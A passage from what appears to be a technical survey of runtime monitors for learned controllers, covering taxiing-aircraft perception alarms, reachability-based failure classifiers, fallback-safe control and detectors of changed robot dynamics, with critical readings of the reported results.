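An alarm is more useful if it also indicates the cause, as with the β-VAE detector. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several recency classifiers at once. One uses camera images, and another uses the estimated distance from the centreline and heading error. A failing camera should change the images but not the aircraft's path, while a new airport may change both because the runway has a different shape.

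In the simulator, the monitors detected increasing image noise after an average of 14.92 runs and a new airport after 21.73. Conformal martingales took 38.10 and 62.80 runs, respectively. The researchers then measured how different responses affected the mean squared error of the position estimates.

| Change | Before the change | No response | Ordinary retraining | Wrong response | Right response |
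|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right response to noise is to replace the camera, and for a new airport it is to retrain with extra weight on recent images. In each case, the wrong response is the remedy for the other problem. Replacing the camera achieved almost nothing at a new airport and led to near-perfect recovery from noise. The first result is expected, and so is the second if the simulated replacement just removed the noise.

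An alarm from one monitor doesn't by itself identify the cause, because noise makes the network's estimates worse and so eventually triggers the monitor for new environments too. In a further experiment, the noise monitor responded to noise after an average of 15.51 runs and the environment monitor after 26.15. The operator therefore has to judge by which alarm comes first. This rule gave the correct cause in every trial with noise or a new airport, and in 89 per cent of trials with a change in brightness, for which the researchers had added a third monitor. Using several monitors also creates more chances for a false alarm. The limit is 1 per cent for each monitor, and so 3 per cent for three together.

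Hindy and colleagues also compared their monitors with maintenance that applies every remedy on a fixed schedule. When a change occurred about once in 100 runs, maintenance every 100 runs averaged 5.6 crashes per 1,000 runs, while the monitors prevented them all. Maintenance every 50 runs kept the average error lower than the monitors did (0.248 against 0.281) but still averaged 3.8 crashes, because a change soon after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 runs, before the next maintenance was due. The monitors usually reacted within about 25 runs, so in this experiment reacting in time mattered more for preventing crashes than keeping the average error low.

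### Which states lead off the runway

To protect the current run, a monitor has to judge whether the aircraft is now heading toward a failure. A natural starting point is the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a fixed time if the camera-based controller keeps steering.

Chakraborty and Bansal compute the tube by giving each state a value. Let l(x) = 10 − |p| be the aircraft's distance from the edge of the runway, counted as negative when the aircraft is off the runway. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that an aircraft in state x at time t will reach by the end of the period, T. If the aircraft will get as close as one metre to the edge and then recover, V = 1. If it will go as far as two metres off the runway, V = −2. The tube contains every state with V ≤ 0.

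The calculation runs backwards from T, where V = l. In discrete steps it is

V(x, t) = min( l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) )

where x′ is the state that follows x after one step. To find x′, the program needs to know how the controller steers at x, which depends on the image the camera would record there. No formula gives that image, so the researchers place the simulated aircraft at each of about a million points on a grid, render the image and pass it through the network. They have to render each point only once because many paths share the same states. Simulating a million complete paths would take an estimated 70 days, compared with about 15 hours for a later version that replaces the grid with a neural network.

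The tubes reveal failures that a check for unfamiliar lighting would misjudge. From one starting position, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied correctly. From another position, darkness hid the centreline and the aircraft failed only at night. The successful taxiing at night seems to conflict with the consistent failures after 6:20 pm in Luo and colleagues' simulations, but the two groups used different versions of the network, and the danger of darkness depends on the network and the aircraft's position.

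### A classifier for failures

Computing a tube requires the aircraft's true state and a simulator of the surroundings, so engineers do it in advance and use the result to label images. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day and two levels of cloud. For each tube, they picked 20,000 random states, rendered an image from each state, and labelled the image unsafe if the state lay inside the tube. They trained a classifier on the resulting 240,000 images.

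During taxiing, the classifier evaluates each image separately, like the per-input detectors described earlier. But its labels already account for how the aircraft moves and how the controller will respond, so it does not treat every unfamiliar image as dangerous.

The researchers tested it at 5 pm, a time missing from the training data, on the three training runways and at two new airports. It caught between 90.3 and 97.4 per cent of unsafe images. Most mistakes occurred near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines at one test airport, because none of the training runways had yellow lines. The classifier can therefore fail on unforeseen conditions, which Sinha and colleagues identified as the main weakness of failure prediction.

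Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, add a guaranteed limit on the rate of missed failures. They calibrate the alarm threshold only on unsafe images, choosing it so that about 99.5 per cent of them trigger an alarm. If a new unsafe image comes from the same distribution, the chance of missing it is at most 0.5 per cent. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. In their test, the threshold was so low that an image triggered an alarm even if the classifier gave it only a 1.9 per cent probability of being unsafe.

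At the new time of day and the five airports, recall (the share of unsafe images caught) averaged 99.2 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent for an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent. It fell slightly short of 99.5 because the test images came from different conditions than the calibration images. Accuracy dropped from 94.3 to 89.8 per cent. San Francisco had by far the most false alarms. Its recall was 99.9 per cent, but its accuracy was only 70 to 72 per cent, so nearly 30 per cent of the test images there were safe ones that the classifier flagged. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions raised average recall to 99.5 per cent but lowered accuracy further, to 87.3.

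These rates apply to images from randomly chosen states, in many of which the aircraft is near the edge of the runway or pointing away from the centreline. During normal taxiing, an aircraft is near the line most of the time, so neither rate shows how often the alarm would sound on an ordinary run. The 0.5 per cent limit also applies to each image separately. An aircraft drifting off the runway produces many similar images, and a classifier that misses one may well miss the next.

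### Prediction errors and uncertainty

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal compare the tube with three simpler ways of identifying dangerous images. One flags an image if the network's estimate is wrong by more than a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, and none matched the tube. Some states with large errors were harmless because the aircraft soon recovered, while in other states the initial error was small but the aircraft still ran off the runway.

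Another method trains five versions of TaxiNet and flags an image when their estimates disagree. It sometimes missed dangerous states because the five networks agreed on a wrong answer, and it sometimes raised false alarms near the centre of the range, where the aircraft was safe. The third method, Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection (SCOD), measures how small changes to a network's weights would alter its output for an image. It flags an image if the output depends on the weights in ways that the outputs for the training images did not. The states it flagged matched the tube more closely than those flagged by the other two methods, but it still missed many dangerous states on one side of the runway.

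The comparison maps which states each method flags but gives no detection rates for the three alternatives, so it shows that they make serious mistakes of both kinds but not how often. The tube has an advantage because its designers specified what counts as a failure and simulated the outcome, while SCOD and the five networks had no information about the runway's edge. The maps do show that the accuracy of an estimate is different from the safety of the aircraft, as the system-level argument predicts.

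Unlike the other methods, the tube-based method requires engineers to recompute the tubes and retrain the classifier whenever they change the controller, because the labels describe one particular controller. For example, retraining TaxiNet on images of known failures reduced the volume of the tube by 20 per cent but made a few previously safe states unsafe.

### What slowing down can achieve

Both versions of the classifier can trigger a simple fallback. Each time the classifier flags an image, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s, and it returns to normal control when the classifier labels an image safe. In one test case, Gupta and colleagues found that this reduced the tube from 25.75 to 18.24 per cent of the state space. With the conformal threshold, Chakraborty and colleagues reduced it to 14.83 per cent, which is 42 per cent smaller than without the fallback.

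Part of this gain may come from how the 2024 study measured failure. The system processes 25 images a second, so if it flags every image, the aircraft slows by 0.25 m/s each second and takes 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 m/s. The study's tube covers only the next ten seconds, in which the slowing aircraft travels 37.5 metres instead of the 50 it would travel at a constant 5 m/s. Some aircraft may therefore count as safe only because they have not yet reached the edge when the ten seconds end. Slowing down also has a real benefit, because it gives the controller more time to turn the aircraft before it reaches the edge.

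The remaining 14.83 per cent also includes states in which any alarm would come too late, such as when the aircraft is half a metre from the edge and pointing away from the runway. The controller therefore has to leave the fallback enough room to recover the aircraft while everything still seems normal.

### A controller that keeps a way out

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* builds this room into the controller. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At every step, this controller prepares two plans. The nominal plan uses the camera and pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when the camera-based estimate fails, and it ends in a recovery set, which is a set of states where the machine can stay safe without the camera. A drone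 that has landed in a field is in such a set. For a taxiing aircraft whose wheel sensors still measure its speed, standing still on the runway is an obvious choice.

The designer first decides how much estimation error the controller should tolerate. If x is the true state, x̂ the estimate and e = x − x̂ the error, the estimate counts as reliable when

‖Ae‖∞ ≤ α

where the matrix A sets the relative weight of different errors and α the overall limit. The fallback plan must keep the machine safe for every error within this limit and every disturbance the designer has allowed for, such as wind.

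Suppose the limit allows an error of one metre in position and three degrees in heading, and the aircraft needs 20 metres to stop. If the aircraft appears to be parallel to the centreline, it could drift sideways by up to 20 × sin 3°, or about one metre, while braking. The drift and the position error add up to about two metres, so the controller has to keep the estimated position within eight metres of the centreline instead of ten. A larger α makes the controller more cautious in normal operation but means it uses the fallback less often.

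The two plans must begin with the same action so that the fallback is still available if the alarm sounds one step later. The aircraft has then carried out the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the second without a new position estimate, which might already be wrong.

Two simulations of a drone moving in a vertical plane show the benefit of keeping a fallback available. In one, the drone's vision fails as it is about to land. An ordinary predictive controller crashes, while the fallback-safe controller flies up and away. In the other, the drone has to cross a busy road where it must not land. The fallback-safe controller slows down on the near side and crosses only when it has found a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looks for a fallback only after the failure comes down on the road. The fallback-safe controller had a perfect monitor in both simulations,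 so the results support the planning method but do not test fault detection.

### Calibrating the alarm on real faults

A real monitor has to detect when the error exceeds α without access to the true state. It can use any anomaly score, including the output of the detectors in earlier sections, calibrated on recorded runs for which engineers know the true state. The calibration keeps only one score from each run in which the estimate became unreliable, taken at the first moment this happened. This avoids the problem of correlated images, which Luo and colleagues avoid similarly by taking one image per run.

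The alarm sounds when the current score exceeds enough of these fault scores. Suppose the designer accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault and has recorded 99 fault scores. The alarm then sounds when the current score exceeds at least nine of them. By the same ranking argument as for p-values, a new fault's score has a 9 per cent chance of being too low to trigger the alarm.

The resulting guarantee covers the whole run:

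P(the run stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

Here δ is the chosen risk and n is the number of recorded faults. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of recorded faults and faults in operation, and is zero if the two are the same. To make D zero, engineers have to record the calibration runs with the same fallback-safe controller and in the same range of conditions as in operation. They can do this safely by using the true state to trigger the fallback exactly when each fault occurs.

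A useful monitor needs at least ten recorded faults for a total risk of 10 per cent, and at least 100 for a risk of 1 per cent. With exactly ten, the alarm sounds whenever the current score exceeds the lowest recorded score. If the score is only weakly related to the actual error, the alarm will sound often in normal operation. The aircraft may then stop on almost every run, even though the guarantee still holds.

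The guarantee also assumes that the equations of motion are known, disturbances stay within their limits, a recovery set exists and the fallback measurements stay accurate. It therefore covers an unexpected failure of the camera-based estimate but not an icy runway that makes the brakes weaker than the model predicts. Calibration on rainy runs does not justify the same confidence in snow, because D would be unknown there.

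The paper's rain example shows a kind of failure that a drift monitor could not prevent. In 20 simulated runs, the aircraft starts in clear weather and rain begins after 20 seconds. The position estimates deteriorate at once, and all 20 aircraft run off the runway. Luo and colleagues' monitor would need at least 13 runs to respond. The researchers report that, in tests with the same simulator, their controller kept the aircraft safe with few false alarms, using orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the perception network required. The smaller number of samples is plausible because the calibration sets only one threshold, whereas retraining adjusts an entire network.

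### Widening the margin instead of switching

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) takes a more gradual approach, widening the safety margins as perception becomes more uncertain. The last three letters stand for control barrier function, a function h that is at least zero in safe states. The controller may choose only actions that keep h from falling below zero. For the taxiing aircraft, h could be 10 − |p|. If the estimated position may be wrong by m metres, the condition becomes

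10 − |p̂| − m ≥ 0

The aircraft is allowed to appear up to nine metres from the centreline when m = 1, but only six when m = 4. It can therefore respond to slightly blurred images by staying closer to the line instead of stopping.

A wider margin is less useful when perception fails suddenly. If the aircraft is seven metres from the line when m rises from one to four, it has to steer back using an estimate that has just become unreliable. If m exceeds ten, no position satisfies the condition and the aircraft needs a fallback anyway. The margin also widens only if the system detects that its estimate is uncertain. The five versions of TaxiNet sometimes agreed on a wrong position, and a margin based on their disagreement would have stayed narrow in those cases.

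## Simulated robots whose physics changes: checking predictions against what happens

A weakened motor or a heavier load leaves a robot's sensors intact but changes how the robot responds to commands. Most of the monitors described so far check sensor readings, so they may react to such a dynamics shift only after it has put the robot in an unfamiliar state. A more direct method forecasts the next sensor reading from the current reading and the command, and raises an alarm if the forecast is wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly on simulated robots whose sensors report positions, angles and speeds as a short list of numbers.

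### Forecast errors as a score

Engineers record normal runs and train a model f to predict the next reading s′ from the present reading s and the action a. During operation, the nonconformity score is the squared error

‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

The detector has to wait for s′, so it can judge an action only after the robot has carried it out.

Control engineers have tested machines this way since the early 1970s, usually with a model derived from physics instead of a neural network. They call the difference between the measurement and the prediction the residual. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a machine's state from noisy measurements, computes a residual r at every step and the covariance matrix S that r should have. If the model is right and the noise is normally distributed, rᵀS⁻¹r follows a chi-square distribution, so engineers can calculate the alarm threshold instead of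 tuning it.

Residuals from an accurate model also avoid the correlation that affected the camera-based detectors. The residuals of a correct Kalman filter are independent because each forecast already uses all the useful information in earlier measurements. A learned model's residuals are only approximately independent. For example, a model that predicts too low a speed whenever a robot's foot is on the ground makes a run of similar errors at every footfall.

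A small example shows how this differs from checking each input alone. Suppose the speed v of a motorised cart changes from one step to the next according to

v′ = 0.9v + 0.5u

where u is the motor command. In the training data, the speed averages 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, and the model's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The table compares a fast but normal manoeuvre with a weakened motor that adds only 0.3u.

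| | Fast manoeuvre | Weakened motor |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before (m/s) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Command u | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predicted speed (m/s) | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| Measured speed (m/s) | 2.11 | 1.08 |
| Distance from average training speed | 4.4 standard deviations | 0.3 standard deviations |
| Prediction error | 0.5 standard deviations | 6 standard deviations |

With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, a per-input detector flags the fast manoeuvre and misses the weak motor. A prediction-error detector with the same limit does the reverse.

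The weak motor is detectable only while the controller uses it. At u = 0.05, the weakness lowers the speed by 0.01 m/s, well within the model's usual prediction error. The model also has to be accurate at 2 m/s. The training data contain few such speeds, and a neural network that extrapolates badly would raise a false alarm there.

The model also needs the command as an input. Suppose the controller is equally likely to choose u = 0.6 or u = 0 at 1 m/s. Without the command, a model could only predict a speed of 1.2 or 0.9, with an average of 1.05, so the weak motor's 1.08 would look normal. Even a large error doesn't show whether the cart is in danger. The cart-pole study in the section on race cars addresses that question.

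### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Mohamad Danesh and Alan Fern built an early set of tests for this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*. They used seven simulated machines, including a cart that balances a pole, a lunar lander and a four-legged walker, each with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. For each machine they recorded 10,000 normal episodes and 1,000 episodes for each of eight faults. The sensor faults were noise, readings stuck at zero or multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The physical faults were wind from the left or right, altered gravity, and altered masses, lengths or engine power.

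Each fault began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the episode. Danesh and Fern kept the faults mild enough that the machine did not immediately fall or crash, because those failures are trivial to detect. In the pole-balancing task, for instance, the average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448.

The forecaster is a recurrent implicit quantile network. "Recurrent" means that the network has a memory of earlier readings, and the quantile part lets it forecast a range of outcomes. The network receives a number q between 0 and 1 as an extra input and learns to return the value that the next reading will stay below with probability q. For q = 0.9, training penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast 10 per cent of the time. Random values of q produce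 random samples from the forecast distribution.

The detector samples eight forecasts from each of five separately trained models. Its score is the average absolute distance between these 40 forecasts and the actual reading, and a CUSUM accumulates the scores. But when normal behaviour is hard to predict, the forecasts spread widely, so the score is high even if the reading falls in the middle of them.

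The network forecasts Δ steps ahead by feeding each one-step forecast back in as the next reading. A longer horizon helps with slow faults. If a sensor drifts by 0.001 per step, a one-step forecast starts from a reading that already contains the earlier drift, so the fault adds only 0.001 to the error. Over 20 steps it adds 0.02, which is 20 times as much. If the ordinary errors are independent from step to step, they grow only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the drift becomes about 4.5 times as large relative to them. In the tests, longer horizons made drift easier to detect but made detection much worse for sensors stuck at zero.

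Danesh and Fern's formula compares the first readings after a fault begins with forecasts made before it, so an abrupt fault could in principle trigger an immediate alarm. They nevertheless describe the horizon, Δ, as a lower limit on the detection delay, because a forecast made when the fault begins cannot be checked until Δ steps later. In their experiments, the delay did grow by about Δ, and false alarms did not decrease.

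With a one-step horizon, the AUROC averaged 0.96 for sensor faults and 0.83 for physical faults. Physical faults may have been harder to detect partly because the network forecasts from past readings without the action. But a trained controller usually chooses similar actions in similar states, so the network can often infer the action from the readings. On a two-link swinging arm, replacing the network's memory with a fixed window of recent readings lowered the average AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78.

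False alarms occurred in 7 to 17 per cent of normal steps, which is far too often for practical use, and Danesh and Fern call for improvements by orders of magnitude. The high false-alarm rate also makes the short detection delays, which averaged between 2.6 and 7.3 steps, less impressive, because a detector that raised alarms at random in 10 per cent of steps would take only about ten steps on average to raise one after a fault began.

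### Two features instead of a forecast

*DEEDEE* replaces the forecaster with two simple features of the last ten readings from each sensor. One is their mean. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σᵢ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)²

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the readings, and s and σ are constants. If a reading rises steadily by 0.1 per step, d is 2.85, and with s = 1.5 and σ² = 5 the similarity k is about 0.85. If the sensor freezes, d is 0 and k rises to 1.5. An isolation forest then measures how unusual the two features are. It splits the training data repeatedly at random values, and unusual points end up alone after a few splits. The detector averages the results over all sensors.

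The developers argue that this method works because faults usually change either the overall level of a signal, which changes the mean, or its short-term shape, which changes k. This is plausible, but k is only a crude measure of shape. Shuffling the first nine readings leaves both features unchanged, so the detector misses any fault that affects only their order. The developers also suggest that rescaling a signal does not distort k, but the formula does not support this, because doubling every reading makes d four times as large.

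They compared DEEDEE with two earlier detectors. PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that Haider and colleagues published in 2023, forecasts the next state from the present state and action. DEXTER, the detector from *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, calculates 794 features for each sensor and window. The table averages the developers' reported AUROC values. The correlated noise in the first two rows changes gradually, so its value at each step resembles the previous one. Pusher and Reacher are simulated robot arms.

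| Type of test | Number of tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the sensor readings | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise that alters the motion | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Pusher, altered actions, mass or forces | 10 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reacher, minor changes of the same kinds | 5 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reacher, severe changes of the same kinds | 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

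DEEDEE did best on correlated noise. Its developers write that it beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy readings, but in one of them PEDM scored 0.87 and DEEDEE 0.82. PEDM's weakness here may have the same cause as the trouble with slow drift, since a one-step forecast that starts from a distorted reading carries over most of the distortion.

In four of the five tests with severe changes to the Reacher arm, the forecaster PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. In those four tests, the robot executed altered actions or an outside force pushed it, so commands had the wrong effect, which a forecast based on the action should reveal. DEEDEE's two window features therefore cannot generally replace a model of the dynamics.

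Speed is DEEDEE's clearest advantage. Training on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The developers' advertised speedup of about 600 times is relative to DEXTER, and the speedup over PEDM is about 110 times. These figures cover only training, and the time needed to score each step matters more in a control loop.

On Pusher, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 in nine of the ten tests, regardless of the fault's type or severity. On Reacher, severe faults were no easier to detect than minor ones. These patterns suggest that part of the AUROC may reflect elapsed time rather than the fault. The developers compared steps after the fault with earlier steps of the same episode, and a robot arm moves differently near the end of its task even when nothing is wrong.

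### Comparing each episode with a fault-free twin

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) removes this effect with matched-time scoring, which pairs each faulty episode with a fault-free twin that starts from the same random seed. If the fault begins at step 166, the AUROC compares the faulty episode's scores from step 166 onwards with the twin's scores over the same steps. Any change that normally happens late in an episode then appears in both sets of scores.

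The correction can be large. One of their eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar motions diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.90 with before-and-after scoring but only 0.54, hardly better than guessing, with matched times. The same detector had reached 0.81 when the researchers labelled the later steps of fault-free episodes as faulty. PEDM fell only from 0.94 to 0.87 and ranked first overall. A robot in operation has no matching fault-free episode for comparison, so the method improves evaluations but cannot trigger an alarm.

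The experiment uses a simulated lunar lander with a single trained controller, and runs 20 faulty episodes for each of nine faults. For each of six of these faults, the table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC. "Window features" are statistics of recent readings, such as their average and spread, and "state density" measures how rare the current state was in the training data. The false positive rate is measured at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of faulty steps, and the delay is measured at each detector's own alarm threshold.

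| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine command | State density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Amplified motion | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradually amplified motion | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Motion amplified only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

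Sensor noise was easy to detect, but changes in the physics were harder to detect. PEDM samples several forecasts and uses the smallest squared error as its score, which avoids the problem with widely spread forecasts described above. If a robot's foot may either grip or slip, the score is low as long as one sample matches what happens.

PEDM's alarms still came very late, because the researchers set its threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of normal data. For the last fault, its mean delay was 334 steps, which is all the steps left in an episode when the fault begins, so PEDM never raised an alarm. On amplified motion, the window features had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised the alarm after only 27 steps.

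The AUROC of 0.927 also came from a drastic fault, in which every change in the lander's state was 2.2 times its normal size. When the changes were 1.6 times normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.83, and at 1.15 times it was only 0.61. A modest loss of engine power might be similarly hard to detect.

State density did best on the stuck engine command because the fault soon pushed the lander into rare states. Matched-time scoring is limited for faults that alter the flight, because the two landers follow different courses after the fault begins and the detector gets credit for noticing the consequences as well as the fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that state density identifies a faulty actuator.

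### Why delays and action-dependent faults stay hard

A delayed observation is a real reading from a few steps earlier, so it looks normal by itself, and so does the change from one delayed reading to the next. Only its pairing with the action is wrong. If the delay is k steps, the detector forecasts from the old state s₍t−k₎ and the current action a₍t₎, but the robot took action a₍t−k₎ in that state. The forecast is wrong only if the two actions differ, so the detector can't detect the delay while the lander keeps firing the same engine.

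In this test, Mittag and colleagues added the delay to recordings of completed flights, so the controller never acted on old readings. If the delay occurred during a flight, the controller would correct errors too late and might make the lander sway. The delay would then be more dangerous and probably easier to detect.

The low AUROC for the action-dependent fault may partly come from the way the benchmark labels steps. Every step after the fault begins counts as faulty, even when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. Suppose the engine fires in a share q of those steps, the detector recognises all of them, and the remaining steps score like normal ones. The AUROC is then

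q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2

With q = 0.27, this comes to 0.635, almost exactly PEDM's result. The published results do not include q, and the altered flight path could also affect the scores. A detector with a low AUROC over individual steps could still detect the fault over a whole episode, because the engine fires many times.

### Running the model backwards

The same researchers then tried to separate real faults from moments that are simply hard to predict. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, they train one model to predict the next state and another to recover the previous state from the next state and the action. The basic score is

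log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

where q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the forward and backward models assign. When a robot's foot hits the ground, both models should find the step difficult, and the subtraction should cancel the shared difficulty. A fault might affect the two directions differently and leave a larger remainder. The detector then applies the time-step calibration and 20-step averaging described earlier.

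To test whether the backward model helped, the researchers compared the detector with a version that used only the forward model, keeping the network size, calibration and averaging the same. They tested both versions in six simulated environments, with ten independently trained controllers in each. The two versions did not differ significantly in AUROC or in the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection. The forward-only version raised its alarms 2.2 steps earlier on average and scored 0.004 higher on the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alarms are correct as the detector catches more faults. Both differences were statistically significant, and the researchers recommend the simpler version.

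They offer two possible explanations. Comparing each score with its normal level at the same time step may already remove the shared difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The backward model may also add little new information, because both models learn from the same transitions.

The full detector outperformed PEDM, with an average AUROC of 0.958 compared with 0.917. The gap was wider for the weakest faults, at 0.923 compared with 0.827. The detector also scored each step in 1.7 microseconds, while PEDM took 222. But the 20-step averaging alone raised the detector's AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity, almost as much as its overall lead, and PEDM scores each step separately. Averaging PEDM's scores in the same way might therefore remove much of the difference.

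Including the action raised the AUROC by only 0.010. A pilot study with one controller and before-and-after scoring had suggested a gain of 0.09, so the weaker evaluation method would have exaggerated the benefit ninefold. The controllers chose nearly the same action each time in a given state, so a model without the action could usually infer it from the state.

The choice of faults also limits what this small gain implies. The researchers selected fault strengths before testing any detector, and kept a fault for the main comparison only if they could control its strength in all six environments. Only four of the nine faults qualified. Three alter recorded sensor readings, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. This excluded amplified motion, delayed observations and action-dependent physics, the faults for which a forecast based on the action should matter most. Where the researchers could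 test these faults, the results varied widely. For amplified motion, the detector's AUROC was 0.96 on the two-link swinging arm and 0.81 on the lunar lander. For action-dependent physics, it was about 0.90 in the video game Breakout but at most 0.65 on the swinging arm. Delayed observations were hard to detect on both the lunar lander and Breakout, with an AUROC of about 0.68.

### Switching controllers in a particle accelerator

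Some changes in the physics are visible in individual observations, so a detector can catch them without forecasts. In a particle accelerator, for example, magnets steer and focus the beam, and a magnet that shifts position changes the beam's profile. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can correct the beam quickly under familiar conditions, but it may perform worse when a magnet has moved in a way its training did not cover.

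Accelerator researchers have therefore combined it with extremum seeking, a method that makes small trial changes to the settings and follows those that improve the result. Extremum seeking needs no model of the accelerator, so it can keep working when the physics changes. To decide which controller to use, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder on familiar beam profiles. For each new profile, the encoder gives a latent vector z, and the detector computes its Mahalanobis distance from the training data,

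D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal profiles vary little. If the distance is too large, the system switches to extremum seeking. In simulated magnet movements of a kind absent from training, the distance separated the resulting profiles from familiar ones.

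This switch responds to the beam's appearance, not the position of the magnets. If extremum seeking takes over and restores a normal-looking beam, the distance may fall below the threshold, and the switch would then return control to the learned controller while the magnet is still out of place. Comparing the beam's response to each correction with a forecast could still reveal the displacement.

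### Models that barely respond to the controls

A forecast based on the action is useful only if the model has learned what actions do. Suppose the cart's model had learned the effect of a command as 0.3u instead of 0.5u. In the earlier example, it would predict 1.08 m/s, which is exactly the speed the weakened motor produces. With a healthy motor, its prediction would be off by 0.12 m/s. Calibration on normal runs would then raise the alarm threshold to allow for such errors, and the detector would miss the fault.

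*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a more dangerous form of this problem. A robot that plans ahead has to judge an action before carrying it out, so it has no outcome to compare with its prediction. It can check only whether the predicted next state resembles the training data. If the model responds too weakly to the controls, it predicts nearly the same state for a dangerous action as for a safe one, and both predictions resemble the training data.

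Their example is a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed, steers around an obstacle and observes the scene from above. They trained a model only on drives without collisions. These drives include many positions near the obstacle, but the vehicle nearly always steers away from it there, so the data contain little about the effects of other steering commands. In that region, the model underestimated the effect of steering. When the commands were altered, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples still accepted them on average, however far they departed from the recorded ones. Disagreement among several models sometimes fell as the commands became less familiar, because all the models made the same mistake.

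Yu and colleagues state a condition under which such a detector must fail. Let u* be a familiar command in some state, u another command, and d = ‖u − u*‖ the distance between them. Suppose that, for all commands with d < r:

- the true next state changes by at least m·d
- the predicted next state changes by at most L·d, with L smaller than m
- the novelty score changes by at most K times the change in the predicted state.

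Let γ be the gap between the alarm threshold and the score of u*, and let ε₀ be the model's prediction error for u*. Then for any error size E, the detector accepts every command that satisfies

(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ min(r, γ/(KL))

even though the prediction for that command is wrong by more than E.

In the proof, the score rises by at most KLd, which is no more than γ, so it stays below the threshold. The true and predicted states move apart by at least (m − L)d. The error at u* can offset at most ε₀ of this, so the remaining error is greater than E.

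Suppose m = 1, L = 0.2, K = 1, γ = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.05 and r = 2. For E = 0.35, the lower limit is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.2/0.2 = 1. The detector therefore accepts every command between 0.5 and 1 away from the familiar one, even though the model's prediction for each is wrong by more than 0.35. If the model responded more strongly, with L = 0.8, the lower limit would be 2 and the upper limit 0.25, so no command would meet the condition. A stricter threshold (smaller γ) also narrows the range but rejects more ordinary commands.

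To address this, Yu and colleagues penalize the model during training when it responds too weakly to small changes in the command. They apply the penalty only where the training data are dense, because forcing a response elsewhere could make the predictions worse. They report better detection and safer planning in simulated tasks and on a real robot. The penalty sets a minimum size for the response but not its direction, so a model can satisfy it and still predict that steering left will move the vehicle to the right. Only data that show the effect of different commands can correct that error, and such data are risky to collect near an obstacle.

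## Forecasting other road users: alarms that follow the error's normal changes

An automated car has to forecast where nearby vehicles will go before it can choose a gap or decide to brake. The forecaster is the learned component, so its errors directly measure how well that component is working. But those errors also rise and fall in ordinary traffic, so a detector has to distinguish a difficult junction from a real distribution shift. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) models this normal variation as switches between hidden error levels.

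### Why the error changes in normal driving

The forecaster receives the recent positions of nearby vehicles, sometimes with a map, and predicts the next L positions of each. The error for one chosen vehicle is the average distance between its predicted positions p̂ and its actual positions p:

e_t = (1/L) Σ ‖p̂_{t+ℓ} − p_{t+ℓ}‖, with ℓ running from 1 to L

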